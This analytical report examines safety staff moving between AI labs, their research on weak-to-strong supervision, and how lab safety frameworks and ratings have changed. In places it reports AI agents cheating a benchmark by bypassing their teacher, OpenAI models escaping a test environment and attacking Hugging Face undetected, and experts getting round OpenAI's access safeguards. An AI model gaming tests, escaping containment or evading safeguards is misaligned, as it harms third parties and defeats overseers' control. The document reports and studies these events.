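Headcounts also give everyone the same weight, so David Robinson's departure from OpenAI counts the same as that of a recruit who leaves after a month. Robinson was the lead writer of OpenAI's launch reports until October 2026 and also led transparency work on its safety team, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

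Robinson resigned at about the time OpenAI fired three other safety researchers, a dispute covered in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch's report on Robinson did not connect the two. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". With tenures that short, steady departures from any department are to be expected.

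OpenAI's second-in-command, chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer also left around the same time as the safety staff in summer 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes a source who saw the executive departures as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders before the company went public. It also lists the safety staff who left, including Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. None of these reports compares the departure rate of safety staff with everyone else's, so they don't show that OpenAI loses safety staff unusually fast. Kokotajlo's figure of nearly half in a few months would be high for almost any department, but it covers one small group in one bad year.

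### How many safety staff there are now

OpenAI also hires staff. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) summarises Kolter's testimony about the company's safety staff in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's case against it. He included the teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, investigations, and the document that sets out how models should behave. Most of those jobs fall outside what Kokotajlo was counting, so the difference between his 16 and Kolter's 200 does not show that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold. The two figures are compatible with a large rise in the number of people making current products safe and a fall in the number working on long-term control.

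Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, mostly by hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales. If 200 of the 4,500 worked on safety, they made up 4.4% of the staff, and keeping that share at 8,000 would take about 355 people. OpenAI could therefore have more safety staff than ever but fewer per product launched.

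Olson (2026), a newspaper columnist, tried to count safety staff across several labs in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and called the result "a rough estimate". She found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees (3.4%), according to the summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The count doesn't include Meta. Her column doesn't define a safety job, and Mentat points out that alignment research, content moderation and policy are very different kinds of work.

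The differences between labs are more informative than the average. OpenAI had roughly 200 safety staff, whereas press reports put xAI's team at two or three people. Even if loose definitions make these counts wrong by a factor of five, xAI's team is far smaller. One experienced hire would enlarge it by a third or a half, but would enlarge OpenAI's by only half a percent. The headcounts suggest that safety staff are scarcest at xAI, though they don't prove that it is the least careful lab. None of the leavers whose destinations are known here went to xAI.

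### Which way people move

In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks careers in the technology industry, published the best-known figures on movement between labs. It found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Part of the imbalance arose because Anthropic was then a smaller company that was hiring fast and had fewer people to lose, but ratios this large are hard to explain by size alone.

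These figures describe engineers in general, and safety staff may not move in the same way. It would be difficult to separate the two using career records, which academic studies of AI hiring also use. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026) describes Scandinaro's online profile, which lists him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic from May 2025 to February 2026. Before that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, working on synthetic data for its Gemini models. His move to OpenAI was one of the most important safety appointments of the year, but neither job title identifies him as a safety specialist, so someone sorting profiles by title would probably record it as an ordinary technical hire.

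Fletcher and Vu Khan's network comes closer because it identifies safety-minded people, but it covers only those whose exits make news. Some people who leave don't join another lab. Tech Brew reported that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter about the state of the world and a plan to study poetry.

The boldest estimate of where safety staff have ended up comes from a forum discussion, in which one participant guessed that about 55% of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism work at Anthropic. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has sent many people into AI safety. "Talent-weighted" means that researchers count for more if the participant thinks they are more able. The participant had kept spreadsheets for years and tried the number out on other people. A plain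 count by organisation gave Anthropic well over half, but the first participant thought this was too high. Another participant doubted the claim, especially if it was meant to include people in non-technical work.

This is weak evidence, mainly because nobody else can check the weights. It also leaves out every safety researcher with no connection to effective altruism, and there may be more of those at OpenAI and Google DeepMind than at Anthropic. And it covers only one point in time, so it doesn't distinguish people who left another lab for Anthropic from people who started their careers there.

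Olson's headcount suggests the opposite. If her 373 includes about 200 people at OpenAI, OpenAI employs more than half of the safety staff at the four labs. Both estimates could be right, since hers counts jobs with "safety" in the description and the other counts people whom a particular community admires. The second is arguably more relevant to sorting, because tacit knowledge and standing belong to experienced researchers. The named departures and SignalFire's ratios are consistent with the second estimate, so experienced safety staff have probably moved towards Anthropic on balance, though the net number is unknown.

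Staff numbers are a poor guide to what a lab does next. In early August 2026, days after the reported break-up of the preparedness team, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The Next Web observed that the preparedness framework was meant to produce this kind of decision. Anyone judging by the organisation chart would have expected less restraint that month. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and it is unclear whether the people who had left or changed jobs helped build the process behind it.

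## What changed at the labs that hired them

Counts of moves leave out what people did after they arrived, but four careers give some idea. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Andrea Vallone went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI. For each, it helps to know what they had worked on before, what the new lab was already doing, what it started doing after they arrived, and whether it would have done so without them.

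Cases like these can't settle that last point. A fair test would compare Anthropic with a similar lab that hadn't hired Leike, and there isn't one. Outsiders also see mostly papers and announcements, so they would miss someone who privately talked a lab out of a bad launch, and people who publish a lot will look influential. These four people got press coverage because they were already prominent or took prominent jobs, so their experience may not be typical of the evaluators and engineers who make up most safety teams.

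### One research problem at three labs

At DeepMind, Leike built early versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model is trained to score highly on those predictions. This works well as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. People can't reliably judge a million lines of complicated code, an example used to introduce *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study by Leike's team at OpenAI.

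Scalable oversight tackles the problem by giving people help. A model might criticise another's answer or split a large task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Burns and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Leike as one of the sources for the idea of splitting tasks, so he had been working on it since his time at DeepMind.

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation assumes that supervision will stay poor, and looks for ways to make a strong model do better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and GPT-4 as the model under supervision. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained GPT-4 on those labels. To find out what GPT-4 could do with perfect teaching, they also trained it on the correct answers. Their measure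 is the share of the gap that the student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, and "ceiling" is its score after learning from correct answers. With a teacher score of 60%, a student score of 70% and a ceiling of 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

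With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered roughly half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to encourage GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. It did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to how labs train their products. The analogy to humans supervising superhuman models was also imperfect, because GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of human-level work, so its knowledge may have been easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be.

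### Leike and his former colleagues at Anthropic

When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for some time", according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). He then announced three research topics for his new team at Anthropic.

Anthropic would certainly have continued its work on scalable oversight without him. It already employed the researchers who were due to report to him, and it had developed constitutional AI, a training method in which a model's feedback replaces some of the human feedback. Weak-to-strong generalisation is a better test of his influence, because he brought it from OpenAI along with some of the people who had worked on it.

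*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025) uses no teacher. The model labels examples itself, and a search procedure looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from the others and none contradict each other. Two different answers to the same sum, for example, can't both be labelled right. On a test that involved guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the method was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. It failed when "better" meant something the model could not have guessed, such as a preference for poems that mention the sun.

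Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it did as well as a version trained on the human labels Anthropic uses for its products. It scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on maths and coding. Collin Burns, first author on OpenAI's 2023 paper, had moved to Anthropic by then and co-wrote the new paper. He had already tried a similar idea in simpler settings in 2022, so he carried at least part of this research programme from job to job.

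In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues combined the other two topics, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with two small, openly available models as teacher and student. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The nine agents, which shared their findings on a forum, recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000.

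The methods the agents found didn't always work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 94% of the gap on maths but 47% on coding. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, it made no statistically significant difference. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers caught these attempts and disqualified them.

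A follow-up in August tested agents on ten common alignment failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the comparison favoured the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores.

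Agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea also did no better than agents that chose their own, a result that matters more for staff moves. It suggests that, for problems with a clear score, models may soon easily supply some of what a new hire from another lab brings. A lab would still need people to choose what to measure and to catch the cheating.

| Paper | Where and when | Topic | Authors who also wrote the 2023 paper |
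|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | OpenAI, December 2023 | Weak models supervising strong ones | (12 authors) |
| Wen and colleagues | Anthropic, June 2025 | Training without human labels | Burns and Leike, of 15 |
| Wen and colleagues | Anthropic, April 2026 | AI agents improving weak-to-strong methods | Kirchner and Leike, of 5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic, August 2026 | AI agents reducing alignment failures | Kirchner, of 3 |

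Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner both left OpenAI in 2024 without a reported destination, but these author lists link them to Anthropic. Counting Leike and Schulman, at least four of the 13 named people who left OpenAI went on to work with Anthropic.

None of the first authors at Anthropic had worked on the 2023 paper. Both 2026 studies came at least partly from the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which outside researchers work with the company's staff. If Leike and Kirchner mostly supervised, their moves helped train new safety researchers. The field needs new researchers so that one lab can hire without leaving a gap at another.

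Anthropic might have done this research without Leike. OpenAI had published its weak-to-strong paper with the code, so any lab could have taken it up. And once models became good at running experiments, other alignment teams would probably have used them for alignment research. But Leike named his topics when he arrived, and papers on two of them followed, some written with his former colleagues and using the measure they had devised at OpenAI. Because he named the topics before the papers appeared, the connection is less likely to be a resemblance found in hindsight. His move probably brought weak-to-strong research to Anthropic earlier, and on a larger scale, than the published paper alone would have.

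It is much less clear that Claude became safer as a result. The assistant trained without human labels was an experiment, and the attempt to use an agent's method at production scale showed no clear gain. The 2026 weak-to-strong code and datasets are public, so a less careful lab could use them too, and could probably afford to, since the original run cost $18,000.

### Schulman's five months

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had long worked on reinforcement learning, joined Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Unlike Leike, he had no complaint about OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He left Anthropic after five months, and neither he nor the company Goldman contacted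 explained why.

Five months is very little time to change how a lab works. The Glasgow physicists took about a year to reproduce Moscow's sapphire measurements, even with expert help. The first Anthropic paper in the table came out 13 months after Leike arrived. Schulman may have given colleagues good advice in his first week, but anything that depended on him training people or earning their trust in his judgement had barely begun.

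He did keep working with Anthropic after he left. In October 2025, by then at Murati's company, Thinking Machines, he and four others wrote *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a study of the written guidelines that labs train their models to follow, known as model specifications. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another, such as fairness to poor customers against a company's profits, and put them to 12 models from four labs. In over 70,000 cases, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

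The requests on which the models disagreed were useful for finding faults in the guidelines. When Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, all five broke it 5 to 13 times as often on those requests as on others. Some of the guidelines conflict. For example, a model that assumes good intentions, as the specification requires, may help with something dangerous.

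A former OpenAI researcher at a third company helped Anthropic staff find problems in OpenAI's rules, and they published the results for anyone to use. Outsiders can't tell whether his months at Anthropic made the collaboration possible, since he could easily have known some of these people already. But a short stay may do more to create working relationships than to change a lab's habits, and those relationships can survive the next job change.

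### Vallone and the safety of today's products

Andrea Vallone brought a different kind of knowledge to Anthropic in January 2026. She had spent three years at OpenAI, where she worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models and founded the team that researched how models should behave. In her last year there, she led research on how a chatbot should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on it or show signs of mental illness. By then some users, including teenagers, had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and several families had sued. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* notes that she reports to Leike at Anthropic. Sorting tends to build on itself in this way, as respected researchers who have already moved receive those who follow.

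Vallone had also helped develop the training behind rule-based rewards, according to *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. In this method, a model checks each answer against written rules, for example that a refusal shouldn't lecture the user, and the result becomes part of the reward in training. Another lab can easily copy the method, but good rules are harder to write. A curt refusal might harm a distressed person, but so might an endlessly patient chatbot that takes the place of friends. Vallone said the question of how to respond had "almost no established precedents", so much of the expertise presumably belongs to the few people who have tried different approaches and seen them fail.

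One such failure, which OpenAI disclosed in August 2025, was that its safety features could degrade during long conversations. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes several remedies that OpenAI also made public: an eight-person council on users' wellbeing, better responses in sensitive conversations and easier access to crisis hotlines. A rival could read about all of these, but not about the fixes that OpenAI tried and dropped, which Vallone would know.

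Even so, an improvement in how Claude handles such conversations would be weak evidence of her influence, because lawsuits and US Senate hearings had given every company with a popular chatbot a reason to work on the problem. Companies also don't credit product changes to individuals, so her contribution will be harder to trace than Leike's, although it may reach users much sooner.

### Scandinaro at OpenAI

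Dylan Scandinaro's appointment as head of preparedness in February 2026 is the best-documented case of safety experience moving from Anthropic to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that chief executive Sam Altman planned to work with him on changes across the company. Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was not much time.

OpenAI had had a safety framework since 2023, and before it hired him it had said that some of its upcoming models might pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. Rogelberg notes that it was already training models to refuse dangerous requests of this kind and improving its monitoring. He had also spent only nine months at Anthropic, so he was not deeply immersed in its ways of working.

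About two months after Scandinaro joined OpenAI, it and Anthropic made different decisions about similar models. Anthropic kept Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, from general release. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public, although Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* judged it nearly as capable of carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI relied on safeguards that allow worrying requests only from people it has vetted. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around those safeguards with six hours of expert work. If OpenAI had hired Scandinaro to bring it Anthropic's caution about releases, this launch suggests that hiring him did not have that effect. He may have argued against the launch or thought the safeguards were good enough. His job did not give him the final say on the model or its release date.

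The biggest changes came after he left the post. Over the summer it emerged that OpenAI models under evaluation had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Next Web reports that the breakout went undetected for months. The warning about the hacking abilities of OpenAI's next model, Astra, followed in early August. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework.

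Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to those two events. OpenAI also began requiring a new kind of monitoring during the later training of its most capable models. Classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold.

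Scandinaro may have pressed for some of this, and the team he led may have built the tests that raised the alarm about Astra. But almost any lab would tighten its monitoring after its models attacked another company, and a head of preparedness presumably can't add a fifth to the cost of training unless more senior managers agree. When he resigned in 2024, Leike listed monitoring and preparedness among the subjects that deserved far more of OpenAI's attention. The company made this monitoring compulsory more than two years later, after an accident. The breach seems to have influenced OpenAI more than either man's advice, although the advice may have helped the company decide what to do once it was willing to act.

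OpenAI's published safety documents are no better as evidence of one person's influence. A new test or a franker passage in a 2026 launch report could come from the report's lead writer, David Robinson, or from the teams who supplied the results. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from isolated test environments during research to monitoring inside the company and protections for public use. It reads like a response to the events of the summer, but by then Scandinaro had been in a different job for more than three months.

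### Safety hires at xAI and Meta

Leike, Schulman, Vallone and Scandinaro all moved between labs that already had large safety teams. To raise the minimum safety standard across labs, people who move would have to improve practices at labs with weaker records, and there is much less evidence about those labs.

xAI did seek advice on safety when it was new. In 2023 Elon Musk recruited Dan Hendrycks, the director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, according to Fortune (2023). The same article lists early technical staff who had worked at OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. xAI therefore began with an adviser who specialised in catastrophic risk and with engineers from labs that did safety research.

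That start doesn't seem to have produced a strong safety culture. By early 2026, one former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. This person said Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* reports that a new organisation chart showed no safety team, and that staff settled many decisions about what to release in a company-wide group chat that included Musk.

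These anonymous complaints came from people who had left, some of whom may have had other grievances. Tests of the company's model, Grok, give the complaints some support. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok 4 was more likely than other models to answer requests that those models treated as harmful. They mostly used Claude models as judges, which may have biased the comparison, though probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

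In MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), Musk answers that safety is everyone's job. This has some merit, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for merging its safety team into research. But OpenAI still has named leaders for particular risks, so a new safety hire there knows whom to report a problem to. According to the former employees, a new safety hire at xAI would have to persuade Musk.

In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok and left xAI in September 2025, says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) says Kim feared that Grok might encourage discrimination and help to spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, had commented. Kim now runs a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*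 (2026). These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, xAI fired an employee for doing roughly what a cautious hire from another lab would do.

Someone who joined xAI to work on safety could still run evaluations, train models to refuse the worst requests and fix problems that embarrass the company. In the total-risk model, even a small improvement at the riskiest lab can outweigh the loss elsewhere, so that person could be worth having there even if managers usually ignored them. This assumes they brought no capability knowledge and stayed long enough to finish something.

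The evidence on Meta is even thinner. The Next Web reports that at least seven researchers left OpenAI for Meta in 2025, but it doesn't say whether any of them had worked on safety.

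## Published safety frameworks and ratings as a measure of the floor

Outsiders know little about the safety staff at xAI and Meta, but both companies have published safety frameworks, and independent groups have graded both companies alongside their rivals. The grades give a rough idea of whether the safety floor has risen. The frameworks' publication dates also allow a simple check on whether hires carried the practice from lab to lab. If they did, each later adopter should have recruited safety staff from an earlier one before it published its own framework.

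### How the frameworks spread

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks that companies have published. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

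Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, according to the first edition of the comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, and xAI released a draft, which it finalised in August. Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul, and by December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published frameworks.

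METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that had not published a framework, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor published. If the floor means having any framework, it has risen at xAI and Meta but not at several companies outside the United States.

### What the later frameworks share with the first three

Most of the frameworks consist of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. METR identifies nine elements of the frameworks and records which frameworks contain each one. All 12 include safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights (the files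 that make up a trained model), nine set ability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

Meta's framework contains all nine elements, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI's contains six. It lacks conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. That last element is the rarest, appearing in only seven of the 12 frameworks. It also depends more than any other on the tacit knowledge of experienced evaluators, so a lab without them has good reason to leave it out.

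Two frameworks can contain the same element but differ greatly in what it requires. Meta's threshold for stopping development applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same, Meta could argue that its own was not unique. Frameworks also cover different risks. Google DeepMind's includes manipulation and models that resist human control, while Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

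### How good the documents are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on their content and on how firmly they were worded, so "we will" earned more than "we may consider". The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, and based their 65 weighted criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process.

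Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. The standard is deliberately high because it comes from industries with decades more experience, so the gaps between companies are more informative than the low totals.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%. These provisions are all public. A company could read its rivals' commitments to appoint a risk officer, commission an outside audit or protect staff who report problems, and then make the same commitments. For this part of safety, most labs lack willingness, and a new hire from a more careful lab would bring them little that they could not already read.

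The scores also don't correspond to the size of a lab's safety team. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance and xAI scored 16%, although Google DeepMind does far more safety research. This is probably because Stelling and colleagues graded only what the frameworks promise, and Google DeepMind's framework is vague about who makes decisions.

G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The ranking probably reflects both good advice and the graders' preference for a document written to their own taste. Whichever mattered more, outside advisers helped the company publish a relatively strong framework without having to hire them.

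Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments. In its February draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it might share unredacted documents with such experts. xAI also removed specific ability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Google DeepMind stopped naming the councils that oversee its decisions and added a provision letting it weigh a model's risks against those of competitors' models. Some of these changes may have corrected earlier mistakes, but neither company published a justification that would let outsiders check.

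### How the labs score over time

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI labs on safety since 2024. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades into a score on the US grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

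In the first edition (2024), Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies got a D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The table adds earlier scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Report* (winter 2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
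| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

Among the first five companies, the average score was 1.76 in summer 2025 and 1.78 a year later, while the lowest score fell from 1.06 to 0.65. With Z.ai and DeepSeek included, the average rose from 1.40 to 1.47 and the lowest score from 0.37 to 0.47. The average barely changed in either case, and the floor either fell or stayed close to the bottom of the scale. Different labs have also been at the bottom at different times. Meta climbed from a fail in 2024 to fourth place, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

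These numbers are noisy. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in six months and then more than halved, although it had no published framework at any point, so the swings probably reflect the grading more than any change at DeepSeek. xAI's score fell partly because in 2026, for the first time, it didn't return the institute's questionnaire. The domain grades support this. Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI has gone from a C to a D for sharing information and from a D to an F for governance, and has lost less ground on its framework and its testing. But the reviewers also found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", which agrees with what former employees have said.

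A lab's safety framework can improve while other parts of its safety work don't, as happened at Meta. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C−, and the reviewers praised its more detailed account of how a model might cause a catastrophe. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D−, though part of the drop may come from the indicators for safety incidents and military use that the institute had added to that domain. The reviewers also thought Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable on paper, but noted that Meta was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

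Meta has also become less open. Stanford (2025) reported that Meta's score on a transparency index fell from 60 out of 100 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Stanford had changed its criteria, and the average score fell from 58 to 40, but Meta's fell more than most. Meta had released its main Llama 4 model without a technical report. xAI likewise released Grok 4 without the usual report on its test results, despite committing in its framework to share them.

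Tests of the models avoid some of these problems, because a company can't improve its results by rewording a policy. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker launched in December 2026 that found large differences in how leading models behave when they act on their own. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. The tracker is too new to show a trend.

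### Whether hiring explains the spread

Anthropic was the first lab to publish a safety framework, so it had no earlier adopter to hire from. Its founders came from OpenAI, but OpenAI had no framework when they left.

OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic. There are no reports of a named safety researcher moving from Anthropic to OpenAI in those months, and the first head of OpenAI's preparedness team, Aleksander Mądry, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The best-documented move from Anthropic to OpenAI, Dylan Scandinaro's, happened more than two years later. Google DeepMind's framework has no known connection to a hire from Anthropic or OpenAI either. Most of the 2024 departures from OpenAI came after all three labs had published their frameworks, and the people whose destinations are known went to Anthropic or startups.

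There is no sign that Meta made a safety hire from an earlier adopter before February 2025. xAI's framework relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, as METR notes, and the company's adviser Dan Hendrycks, who is best known for designing benchmarks, may well have shaped it. But he came from a nonprofit, kept his job there, and was advising xAI before Anthropic had published anything. If he did influence the framework, xAI learned from an outside adviser rather than from someone who had left another lab. xAI then weakened its draft.

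This check can't rule out hiring as a cause, because junior staff change jobs without appearing in the news. Even one evaluator moving from Anthropic to OpenAI in October 2023 could have mattered. But other causes fit the dates better, so the pattern can be explained without such a hire.

### Texts, promises and laws

The simplest rival explanation is that labs read each other's policies, which doesn't require staff to change jobs. Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, though it has an interest in believing this. METR's work may also have influenced all three labs at once, again without anyone changing jobs. According to its *Published company policies*, METR still publishes example frameworks and offers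 to advise companies writing one.

The Seoul commitments probably explain the timing of the later frameworks. Nine companies published only after the commitments existed, and every company in METR's comparison that published had signed them. But the companies that signed may already have been willing to publish, so the commitments may not fully explain why they did. Eight of the 20 signers published nothing that METR counts as a framework for severe risks, so a promise to governments with no penalty attached had limited effect.

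Laws shape the safety frameworks that AI labs publish. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act, requires them to set measurable levels of risk. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching American and European deadlines.

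The law is the only channel that can reach a careless lab that doesn't want to improve. But under SB 53 a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. Legislators can fix this by setting the standards themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would impose government safety standards and put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of it would take effect 18 months after it passed.

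Williams and Freund say that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53 and the European rules. Anthropic's safety staff may therefore have done more to raise the floor by helping to write a policy that legislators could borrow from than any of them would have by joining xAI. This is speculative, but it is one way that concentrating safety staff at one lab could help the others.

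### Evaluators who work at more than one lab

Outside evaluators can learn how several labs work without joining any of them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

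METR now has people at both companies, so it can compare how each one runs an evaluation and notice when one of them gives up too early. This is close to what a good hire from another lab would bring, without that lab losing anyone. Confidentiality will limit what METR can pass on, and a few weeks is too short to see results.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of alignment tests each had run on the other's public models. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, had proposed a broader exchange, in which developers report dangerous abilities, accidents and safeguards to one another and to governments. They expected the extra scrutiny to push less cautious developers to adopt other companies' practices. But under their rule of reciprocity, only companies that contribute information receive any, so a lab that won't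 return a questionnaire might not join.

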